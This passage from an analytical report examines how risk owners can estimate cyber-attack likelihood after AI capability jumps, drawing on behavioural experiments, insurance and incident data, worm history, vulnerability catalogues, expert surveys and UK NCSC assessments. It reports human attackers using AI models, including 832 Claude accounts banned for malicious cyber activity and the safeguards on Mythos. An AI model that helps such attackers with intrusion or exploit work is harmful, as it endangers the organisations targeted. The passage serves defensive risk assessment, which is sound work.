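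Massey and Wu told their participants the probability of a switch, which no risk owner knows. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes a 2010 experiment in which participants were not told this probability. Thirty people tried to predict the next number in a long series that varied randomly around an average. The average jumped without warning about once every 25 numbers. The participants knew that the process would change, but not how often or how noisy it was.

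They reacted broadly sensibly. Their learning rate, the fraction of the latest error by which they moved their prediction, rose after surprisingly large errors and then fell gradually as the new average became clear. *Consistency within change* reports the same rise at change points among 219 people who did a version of the task twice. When Nassar and his colleagues also asked for a range that would contain the next number with 85% confidence, people widened the range after a jump and narrowed it again later. The confidence rating in a register should likewise drop after a jump and recover later.

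Individuals differed greatly, however: one person's average learning rate was 0.07 and another's was 0.71. Most behaved as if jumps were much more frequent than they were, yet they adjusted less to real jumps than Nassar's near-optimal model did. Those who expected many jumps predicted well just after a jump and badly in quiet stretches, and those who expected few did the opposite. If risk owners differ as much, the size of a revision will depend heavily on who owns the entry.

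Foucault and Meyniel (2024) report the most favourable results in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*. Their 96 participants did two tasks. In one they tracked the position of a hidden person from where snowballs landed, and in the other the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from the colours it produced. Both changed at random times. The correlation between people's estimates and the best possible ones was 0.96 for positions and 0.80 for proportions.

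The wheel task is closer to a risk register because both involve estimating a probability. A single blue result gives little information about the wheel, whereas one snowball in an unexpected place can reveal that the thrower has moved. After a change, participants moved their estimates almost all the way to the first snowball. With the wheel, their learning rate rose more slowly and was still raised at the eighth observation, much as it should have been. But they saw a new colour every 1.5 seconds, and a risk owner might wait years for eight serious incidents. The wheel task also used a single rate of change, so its results don't rule out system neglect, which appears when people move between stable and unstable settings.

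### Reading the matrix and the words

When a likelihood estimate is revised, people who read the register need to understand the change. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total and found that a matrix did not always communicate risks better than text. Readers understood a matrix with unequal steps better when its labels also increased by multiplication. On the UK matrix, a move from 3 to 4 looks like a rise of a third, but the likelihood grows about fivefold.

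The shape of the matrix also mattered. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet about this research, reports that people who used one common type of matrix got 7 of 18 comparisons between risks right, fewer than the nine expected from guessing if each question had two possible answers. With another shape, which the UK government used in its 2020 register, they got 11 right. The participants were members of the public comparing risks at one point in time, so the results don't show whether readers would notice a revised score or whether professionals would do better.

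Expressing likelihood in words can hide a revision. In *Making sense of risk communications*, a Leeds University Business School podcast, a speaker who has worked with the UK's Met Office on such phrases gives the example of someone who says "unlikely" and means 20%, while the listener hears something close to zero. The speaker also asks listeners to imagine "an unlikely creature" and guesses that they will think of a mythical one. These are illustrations, not measurements, but Sherman Kent found real disagreement of this kind when he asked his colleagues about "a serious possibility". Even a phrase with a fixed range can hide a change. If the likelihood of a threat rose from 0.15% to 4%, an increase of more than 25 times, British analysts would still call it a "remote chance".

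### From participants to risk owners

The experiments reproduce one part of a risk owner's position fairly well, the need to judge from a short and noisy record. Massey and Wu's participants saw only six or ten balls in each sequence. They also underreacted to reassuring evidence. In the first experiment, a red ball should have lowered the typical estimate by 2.8 percentage points, but the estimate hardly moved. A risk owner who responded the same way would keep a raised likelihood too high through a long quiet period.

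Participants in both probability experiments had many chances to learn from their mistakes, because they did at least 18 sequences and found out after each one whether and when the switch had happened. Even so, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found in *Learning to detect change* that although average performance improved with experience, people improved significantly in some of the 12 settings and hardly at all in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was. Risk owners get little feedback on rare attacks, and a year without one could mean that a low score was correct or that the organisation was lucky, so it would be optimistic to expect them to correct system neglect through practice.

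None of these experiments tested how people revise a score they inherited. Participants began each urn sequence knowing that the computer was using the red urn, then revised their own estimates. A new risk owner starts with a number that someone else chose, perhaps for reasons nobody recorded. If people adjust too little from a previous estimate, as Massey and Wu suspect, a new owner might revise an inherited score too little. But the owner may also find it easier to abandon a predecessor's number than their own.

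Participants also did not have to defend a change to a manager or bear its consequences. Massey and Wu suggest that people with a stake in current conditions may be slower to accept that those conditions have ended, and that the cost of changing course encourages delay. Both would apply to a risk owner when raising a score leads to an expensive programme of repairs. An owner who expects more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm has the opposite incentive, and may raise the score before the evidence warrants it.

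## Incident records and insurance claims as a basis for likelihood

A risk owner who doesn't trust unaided judgement can start from a base rate instead. To build one, they choose comparable targets, count the events those targets suffered, divide the count by exposure (the number of targets multiplied by the years of observation), and correct for unreported events.

*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), for example, gives the totals that American insurers filed with state regulators for 2025. Here the comparable targets are holders of cyber insurance policies, and the events are their claims. Insurers received 56,323 claims, 20% more than in 2024, but the number of policies rose by 33% to 5.84 million. Dividing claims by policies gives about 0.96 claims per 100 policies, down about 10% from about 1.07 the year before.

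If one attack in five never led to a claim, the corrected rate would be 0.96 / 0.8 = 1.2 per 100 policies. This correction is the weakest step, because claims data omit these attacks and the assessor has to estimate their share from surveys or other outside evidence. The falling rate also doesn't necessarily mean that existing customers became safer, since it would fall anyway if the new customers were mostly small firms that attackers rarely target.

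### How each step fails after a capability jump

The choice of comparable targets depends on which targets attackers find worth the effort. A small manufacturer may have gone ten years without a serious intrusion because breaking in took more work than a ransom was worth. If a new tool removes most of that work, the records of small manufacturers no longer describe their risk. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that GuidePoint Security, which negotiates ransoms for clients, advises revisiting risk models built on attacker effort.

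Counts of incidents and claims are unreliable when their categories predate the new tool. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 categories in claims data. According to Allianz, this is because most AI-related losses are recorded under labels such as cyber, directors' liability or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Some of these losses come from firms' own use of AI rather than from attackers. But AI-assisted intrusions are just as hard to identify, because a stolen database looks the same whether or not AI helped to steal it.

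Exposure is hard to measure even without a jump. For example, reports disagree on the period covered by the NCSC's figure of about 200 infrastructure incidents. Computer Weekly dated them to January to May 2026, which implies about 480 a year. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) dates them to the twelve months to May, which implies about 200. The longer period is more plausible, since the NCSC's finding that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks also covers a year. After a jump, the assessor also has to discount the years of exposure to less capable attackers.

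The correction for under-reporting can then be wrong in either direction, because stealthier intrusions would lower the share that victims notice and better detection software would raise it. An assessor who keeps using the old share will mistake a change in detection for a change in the number of attacks.

### Intrusion, discovery, publication

The most serious problem is delay, because an intrusion enters the record only after the victim discovers it and someone publishes it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual data breach report, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. It came out in May 2026, but its incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Even the newest incidents were more than six months old at publication, and all of them predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.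 If Verizon keeps the same schedule, the next edition will appear in spring 2027, and only about half of its twelve-month window will follow the announcement.

Delay also distorts records that appear more promptly. Take the 100 firms from the earlier examples, whose intrusions rise from one a year to six a year. Suppose an intrusion takes six months on average to become public, and every intrusion still hidden has the same chance of becoming public each week. In the first six months after the jump, attackers break into three firms on average, but only about 1.4 intrusions become public, including some from before the jump. An assessor who doubles that number to estimate the yearly rate gets 2.8, less than half the true rate of six.

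Actuaries deal with this by checking what share of past claims had arrived by the same point and scaling up recent counts to match. In the example, about 37% of the intrusions since the jump are public after six months, so the assessor would divide the number of known intrusions by 0.37. But that percentage comes from intrusions before the jump. The adjustment will be too small if the new tools leave fewer traces, and too large if they let criminals go from first entry to ransom demand within hours, because victims will then notice sooner.

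Insurance claims add another delay, because their cost can keep growing for years after the insurer records them. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best saw signs of eventual "adverse development" in US cyber insurance, meaning that past claims may cost more than insurers first estimated.

### The record of computer worms

Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show how much a base rate can depend on attackers' capabilities. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) traces major worms from 1998 to 2023 using a dataset compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Seventeen worms qualify, each of which affected a significant number of companies and caused damage that a public source put above $800 million.

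| Period | Major worms | Per year | Attackers, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 13 | 1.9 | almost all low-skilled |
| 2005–2016 | 2 | 0.2 | more skilled |
| 2017–2023 | 2 | 0.3 | states |

The estimate depends heavily on where the assessor starts counting. The whole record gives 0.65 worms a year, or a 73% chance of at least one over two years. Counting from 2005 lowers that chance to 34%. An assessor who looked back eight years at the end of 2016 would have found no major worms, but two appeared in 2017.

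Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better defences. Most early worms spread by email, and a filter Microsoft introduced in 2003 was blocking more than 90% of spam a year later. Microsoft also began to issue security updates on a regular schedule. After it changed the default settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with current updates rose from 5% to 90%. Worms became much harder to build. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took roughly two person-weeks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms of 2017, took at least a person-year of state-level skill. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a hacker group had leaked earlier that year.

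The low rate of worms after 2004 depends on a capability barrier, so it is not evidence that few people want to release them. If AI removed the barrier, the years before 2005 might be a better guide to likelihood than the years since, though still an imperfect one. Email filters and automatic updates remain in place, and people who are able to attack do not always do so. The group behind Conficker infected about ten million systems in 2008 but never used them for a significant attack, because it feared prosecution.

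The dataset's damage figures include $65 billion for the SoBig worm, which Halstead and Righetti consider a substantial overestimate, so some of the 17 may not have passed the $800 million threshold. They still accept the downward trend because they found no reason to think that the exaggeration changed over time, and because separate evidence confirms that many of the early worms infected very large numbers of machines.

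### What the counts show for 2025 and 2026

Before the AI models of spring 2026, a growing share of breaches already began with the exploitation of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that this share rose from 20% to 31% in Verizon's latest data, overtaking the share that began with stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's researchers blame slow repairs more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The share could have risen partly because other ways in became rarer, so it does not show how much the rate of these breaches changed. The UK National Crime Agency's *How Threats Changed in 2025* concludes that the overall capabilities of cyber criminals did not increase that year, although a few attacks caused very serious harm.

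The most current evidence for 2026 comes from catalogues of software flaws. Each publicly disclosed flaw receives an identifier called a CVE, and several organisations list the flaws that attackers have used. The table compares three such lists. The figures for CISA, the US cyber agency, come from *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (heise online, 2026) and *What Attackers Actually Exploited* (Sethuraman, 2026). Those for the security company VulnCheck come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), and those for Google come from *Google* (Greig, 2026).

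| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws (Google) | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August | +113% |
| Exploited flaws (CISA) | 61 a quarter in 2025 | 75 in April–June | +22% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | about 450 in July–December 2025 | 495 in January–June | +10% |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 10.6 a month in 2025 | 17.6 a month in January–August | +67% |

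Only disclosures show an obvious break after the spring. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 severe flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. According to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), Microsoft's monthly updates went from about 100 flaws before June to 1,415 in October, and attackers had used one of the 1,415. Disclosures are good evidence that people can now find flaws much faster, but many of those people are defenders.

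Counts of exploited flaws also rose, but it is hard to say how much of the rise followed the new models. Google's average for 2026 includes the months before April, and CISA's yearly additions had already grown by 32% in 2025, from 185 to 245. *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026), from the security firm Cisco Talos, found additions to CISA's catalogue roughly in line with 2025. The firm's *Don't swing at everything* put the growth at 13% by the middle of the year, and in October the firm reported 37%. This pattern is consistent with a delayed effect, although 37% is not much larger than the rise in 2025.

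These catalogues count exploited flaws. A gang that uses one flaw against a thousand companies adds only one entry, so attacks could multiply while the count stayed flat. The catalogues also differ in what they include. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws, while VulnCheck counts 495. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* describes CISA's catalogue as conservative and limited to what the US federal government can see. An assessor should therefore compare each catalogue's count only with earlier counts from the same catalogue.

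Measures of how quickly attackers exploit new flaws disagree. Garrity found that the median time from disclosure to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of disclosure, almost the same as in the comparison figures for 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited by the day of disclosure fell from 29% to 23%. The surge in new disclosures may have made the average flaw younger, which would shorten the median even if attackers worked no faster. Attackers can still exploit individual flaws very quickly. For example, Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent found and its developers disclosed in early 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

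GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026, and Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) describes a sharp increase in incidents reported by businesses, based on data from the insurance broker Marsh. Such counts come closest to what a register needs, but ransomware counts often rely on websites where gangs name victims who refuse to pay. Among GuidePoint's clients, the share who paid fell from half to about a fifth in a year. If gangs name only those who don't pay, that change alone would increase the number of named victims by more than half, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. GuidePoint's sample was only 29 cases, mostly severe ones, so the real effect may be much smaller.

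National incident totals and insurance claims cannot yet show whether the jump in attacker capability has made incidents more likely. The NCSC's infrastructure figure stops in May, and the American regulators' claims data stop at the end of 2025. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, but that is a forecast. Insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, but prices were falling throughout that period. A 5% price cut with unchanged losses would lift a ratio of 48.7% to 51.3%.

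An attack that someone stops in time may never enter these records. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown flaw on a wide scale, with attack code that Google believes AI helped develop. Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the code first. A count of harmful incidents would then leave out the attempt, even though it is evidence of what attackers can do.

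### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

AI developers can see some attackers at work before any victim notices. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so they are not a random sample of all banned accounts. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions.

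Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat, including how clear the person's intent was and how skilled they seemed, a judgement made partly by Claude. Another 35 points at most reflect how far the model could help with the requested harm, and up to 30 reflect the actual or potential impact. The points are added, whereas the usual risk formula multiplies its factors, so an account that scored zero for impact could still reach 70. They chose this method so that dangerous requests would stand out even without a known victim, and they state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

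The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose 1.7-fold, from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Much of this increase consists of accounts that moved from low to medium, so it is not a 1.7-fold increase in high-risk attackers. Between a third and just over half of the accounts reached the medium cut-off, so it must lie near the middle of the scores, where a modest general rise could carry many accounts across it.

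The techniques changed less than the scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12%, while requests to list the user accounts on a target system rose by 8.9%. A request of the second kind usually means the attacker is already inside. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines in a victim's network. Guru and colleagues take the shift towards live operations as a sign that AI is helping less skilled people do more dangerous work.

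The study acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and a plausible change in detection could explain all of it. The same increase would appear, with no change among the attackers, if riskier accounts became about 2.5 times as likely as before, relative to the others, to be caught and included. The study also omits people who evaded detection, used another company's model or ran a freely downloadable one. It doesn't report how many attacks the accounts carried out, so it can't supply an attempt rate. It ends in March 2026, just before Mythos. For a register, it is mainly useful as an early indication of which kinds of attacker are adopting AI and for what.

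### Little effect, or not yet

Apart from disclosures, most 2026 measures have risen only moderately, and early exploitation has hardly changed. Garrity concludes that the warnings about AI have been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's search programme.

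This is good evidence that AI-found flaws are not unusually attractive to attackers. It does not show whether attackers use AI to exploit flaws that other people found, as Google's researchers suspect. Still, more flaws might matter little because attackers already had far more than they used. In early 2026, the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list was only 1.4% of the number disclosed.

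Alternatively, the data may lag behind the attacks, or the attacks may lag behind the capability. Garrity himself notes that exploitation often begins months or years after disclosure. Halstead and Righetti point out that, when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, so many attackers may have had nothing comparable.

A quiet period is much less reassuring when intrusions take time to become public. In the earlier calculation for the 100 firms, six quiet months lowered the probability that attackers were already using the new tool from 50% to about 8%, but that assumed every intrusion became known at once. If intrusions take six months on average to become public, six months without a published intrusion lowers the probability only to about 29%.

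Several observations would help to separate the two explanations:

- Flaws of the same age: if the data lag, flaws disclosed in early 2026 should overtake those from 2024 and 2025 in the number exploited six or twelve months after disclosure. If they still match at twelve months, the jump probably had little effect on this kind of attack.
- Dates of entry: investigators can often establish when an intruder first got in. If many intrusions discovered in 2027 turn out to have begun in mid-2026, the quiet in the 2026 record was false.
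- Attacks on decoys: VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines, which saw attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Decoys record attempts without waiting for a victim to notice. More attempts without more known victims would suggest that defences are holding or that intrusions remain hidden.
- The attackers' skill: if ordinary criminals begin to use methods that only states had used before, the barrier has fallen, even if the total number of incidents has not yet changed.

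The most informative test would come after the release of a freely downloadable model with Mythos-level skills and no safeguards. Attackers would then have ready access, and if exploitation, attacks on decoy systems and newly discovered intrusions all stayed level for a year or more, delay would no longer be a convincing explanation for the lack of an increase.

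## Expert surveys and official assessments

Risk owners who can't wait for incident records to reflect the effects of the AI models of 2026 can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts and combining them.

### How an elicitation works

The organiser first writes questions precise enough that everyone could later agree on the answer. "Will an intruder destroy data at one or more of these 100 firms before January 2029?" is precise enough because it specifies the event, the targets and the date, unlike "Will AI make ransomware worse?"

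Participants then answer alone, because people who hear a senior colleague's figure first tend to stay close to it. This effect is called anchoring, and ten anchored answers may contain little more information than one. Participants compare reasons and revise only after giving a first estimate. Discussion helps when one of them knows something the others don't, such as that a new tool works only on software whose source code is public. But estimates get worse when people simply move towards the majority, so organisers often hide who gave which figure.

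The last step is to combine the answers, and the choice of rule can change the score. Suppose five experts put the chance that attackers will obtain a new tool at 10%, 20%, 25%, 60% and 80%. The median is 25% and the mean is 39%. For each of the 100 firms in the earlier examples, using the median gives a two-year likelihood of 4.3% and a score of 3, while using the mean gives 5.6% and a score of 4. The organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers.

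### Delphi and Cooke's method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often several times. In an early application, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers moved closer together over the rounds, but agreement doesn't make estimates more accurate. After a jump in attacker capability, a whole panel may converge on the same outdated picture of attackers.

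Delphi usually counts every participant equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead weights experts by their accuracy on test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of error at each end. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If pᵢ stands for these expected shares, sᵢ for the shares that actually occur and N for the number of questions, the expert's error is

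2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose ranges miss the true value on one of ten questions, with the other nine values falling evenly around the medians, scores about 0.68. An overconfident expert whose ranges miss six times, three at each end, scores about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. If both experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets nearly 400 times the weight of the second.

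The choice of test questions therefore matters a great deal. People who know the old record well have an advantage on questions about past intrusions, and that knowledge may be least useful just after a jump. It would be better to ask about recent, unpublished results, such as how many of 20 new flaws a particular AI model exploited.

### The worm-risk survey

Halstead and Righetti, whose history of computer worms appears in the previous section, also surveyed experts about a possible jump in attackers' abilities. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey covered worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, like the two that spread worldwide in 2017.

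They consider one ingredient, the "elite exploit", much harder to make than the rest. It is attack code that runs remotely on a victim's machine, needs no action by the victim, gains an administrator's powers or more, and works on over ten million systems. Respondents gave one set of estimates assuming AI improved no further, and another for a scenario called "Elite Exploit Uplift". In that scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

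Halstead and Righetti refined the wording in two trial rounds and invited 33 people, who received about $700 on average for taking part. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid anchoring. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 8 experts on cybersecurity and AI. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. Respondents in the second wave could consider a new report from Anthropic on the misuse of its models, and their estimates of attackers covered a year instead of three months.

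The survey had precise questions and independent answers but no discussion. Halstead and Righetti suggest using Delphi next time and also showing participants their own estimates and reasoning. They had recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. With four experts, the median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person changing their answer can move it a lot.

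### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class it multiplies three quantities: the probability that its members could launch a data-damaging worm, the probability that at least one of them would be willing to, and the damage the worm would do. If pᵢ is capability times willingness for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

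1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Here 1 − pᵢ is the chance that class i does not attack, and ∏ multiplies these chances together. Adding the pᵢ would count some years twice, because more than one class may attack in the same year.

In the researchers' median estimates before any uplift, the leading cyber states have a 95% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, a 100% chance of succeeding at the rest of the work, and a willingness of 3%, so p is 2.9%. For states such as North Korea and Iran, the figures are 33%, 100% and 4%, so p is 1.3%. Organised groups of about ten hackers contribute less than 0.1%, and individual hackers almost nothing. The combined chance is about 4.2% a year. If the worm would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is about $420 million a year.

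Individual professionals contribute almost nothing to the total. Halstead and Righetti put their willingness at 85%, but their chance of being able to write an elite exploit at only 0.1%. Suppose AI raised that chance to 25% and left their chance of completing the other steps at the researchers' estimate of 8%. The total would rise only from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also did the other steps for them, the total would be about 25%. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a new tool removes one obstacle or all of them.

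### Would they attack if they could?

The table gives the median estimates of willingness from the researchers and from the second wave of the survey, with approximate numbers of attackers taken from the survey.

| Attackers | Number | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
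| Organised groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Other capable states | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading cyber states | 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

All three agree about individual hackers, because there are so many of them that at least one is probably willing. They disagree widely about organised groups and states. Individual answers vary even more, from close to 0% to above 60% for every class of attacker.

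Using each group's medians for capability and willingness, the formula gives a yearly chance, before any uplift, of about 4% for the researchers, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The comparison is rough, because multiplying medians does not give the median overall estimate. Halstead and Righetti report that the three sets of estimates agree on the order of magnitude of expected damage. Even so, the chances over two years would be about 8%, 45% and 62%, which fall in two different bands on the UK scale.

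The past record suggests that the experts' figure is too high. Their medians imply that the leading states would release a major worm in about 32% of years, or five or six times between 2009 and 2025, but this happened only once. A figure higher than the past rate would make sense if those states had recently become much less cautious, for instance because of war, but nothing in the survey suggests that the experts had such a change in mind.

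Halstead and Righetti define willingness as the chance that at least one member of a class would attack, so it depends on the size of the class. In retrospect, they think a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

Suppose each of 10,000 hackers has a 0.02% chance of being willing and, independently, a 2% chance of being able. The model multiplies the 86% chance that at least one is willing by 2%, which gives 1.7%. The true chance that at least one is both willing and able is 3.9%. With 100,000 such hackers, the model's estimate rises only to 2.0%, while the true chance rises to 33%. The model avoids this error only if everyone in a class has the same ability, as Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity. That assumption fits poorly with a scenario in which a quarter of professional hackers gain a skill and the rest do not.

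### What respondents expected from uplift

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk without using the model. The table gives their medians for 2026. Halstead and Righetti report the chances after uplift and the size of the increase, from which the baseline chances can be calculated.

| Estimate for 2026 | Respondents | Baseline | With uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
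| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups' estimates of the chance of a very costly worm roughly tripled. Respondents reasoned that ordinary hackers are numerous and less restrained than states, and that a tool that helped them would probably help stronger attackers too. Several expected a dangerous period before defenders caught up. In the risk model, uplift similarly adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

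The baseline damage figures are less credible. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have cost $1 billion or more. Such worms have therefore occurred at a rate of about 13% a year and caused average damage of about $1 billion a year. The respondents' baselines are at least ten times that average. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the difference, because the largest attacks should account for most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' estimates implausible.

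The ratio between the two estimates may be more reliable than the estimates themselves, because a person who sets both too high by the same factor still gets the ratio right. A risk owner could therefore assume that uplift would roughly triple the risk without adopting the 12% or 41% figures. The tripling still depends on the scenario's assumption that anyone can obtain the tool without safeguards. The median respondent thought that keeping such a model behind safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving selected defenders four months' early access, although individuals disagreed about how much.

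### Forecasters have been slow to expect AI progress

Halstead and Righetti also asked when AI would reach the uplift threshold. Their summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. They now call these forecasts conservative, meaning too late. When the first wave answered, AI models could find flaws but were poor at writing working attack code, and Mythos changed that within a year. Because of the safeguards on Mythos, they do not think any model has met their threshold, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

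In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already had.

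The Institute found the same kind of error in its 2022 forecasting tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%.

Forecasts were too late in all three of these cases, so a risk owner should treat an expert's date for a new attack capability as more likely to be late than early. The cases don't prove that forecasters are always too slow, and they are not independent, since the same rapid progress in AI surprised everyone. They also don't show which group to trust. The superforecasters were further off than the specialists on the Olympiad but expected elite exploits two years earlier than the experts did.

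For a risk register, the organiser should ask experts how likely the capability is to arrive within the period the estimate covers, rather than when they expect it to arrive. An expert whose median date is 2031 may still see a 15% chance that the capability will arrive by mid-2028, and the 15% is the relevant figure for an estimate that runs until then.

The errors concern when a capability would arrive, not how much harm it would do. The biosecurity experts expected the AI result years later than it came, but they may have been right that it made an epidemic five times as likely. Such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check that estimate yet.

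### Three British assessments

Governments also ask experts, but usually publish a judgement in words instead of individual estimates. The NCSC has published three assessments of AI and cyber attacks since the start of 2024. The assessments use the standard British intelligence terms for probability, in which "unlikely" means about 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

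The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over two years, mainly by helping attackers write convincing messages and study their targets. For malware and attack code, it expected only "minimal uplift" for organised criminals and saw a realistic possibility of uplift for the most capable states. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI and advised keeping that assumption under review.

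In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis to finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, where it expected the most significant development. It judged that AI was highly likely to help skilled attackers discover unknown flaws, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It also replaced the earlier assumption of no breakthrough with a warning that "technical surprise is likely."

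The NCSC published its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, alongside its annual review in late 2026. The agency now thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attacks on infrastructure could include ransomware, and that criminals and states, including China and Russia, are increasingly using AI.

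| Assessment | Looks ahead to | Likely or more | Unlikely | Breakthroughs in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | more attacks, with greater impact | advanced uses before 2025 | assumed not to happen |
| May 2025 | 2027 | AI helps skilled attackers find unknown flaws | fully automated advanced attacks | surprise "likely" |
| Late 2026 | 2028 | AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure | AI changes attackers' goals | "major step change" |

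The entries in the last row about attackers' goals and the step change come from two NCSC publications, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) and the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The blog post adds that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

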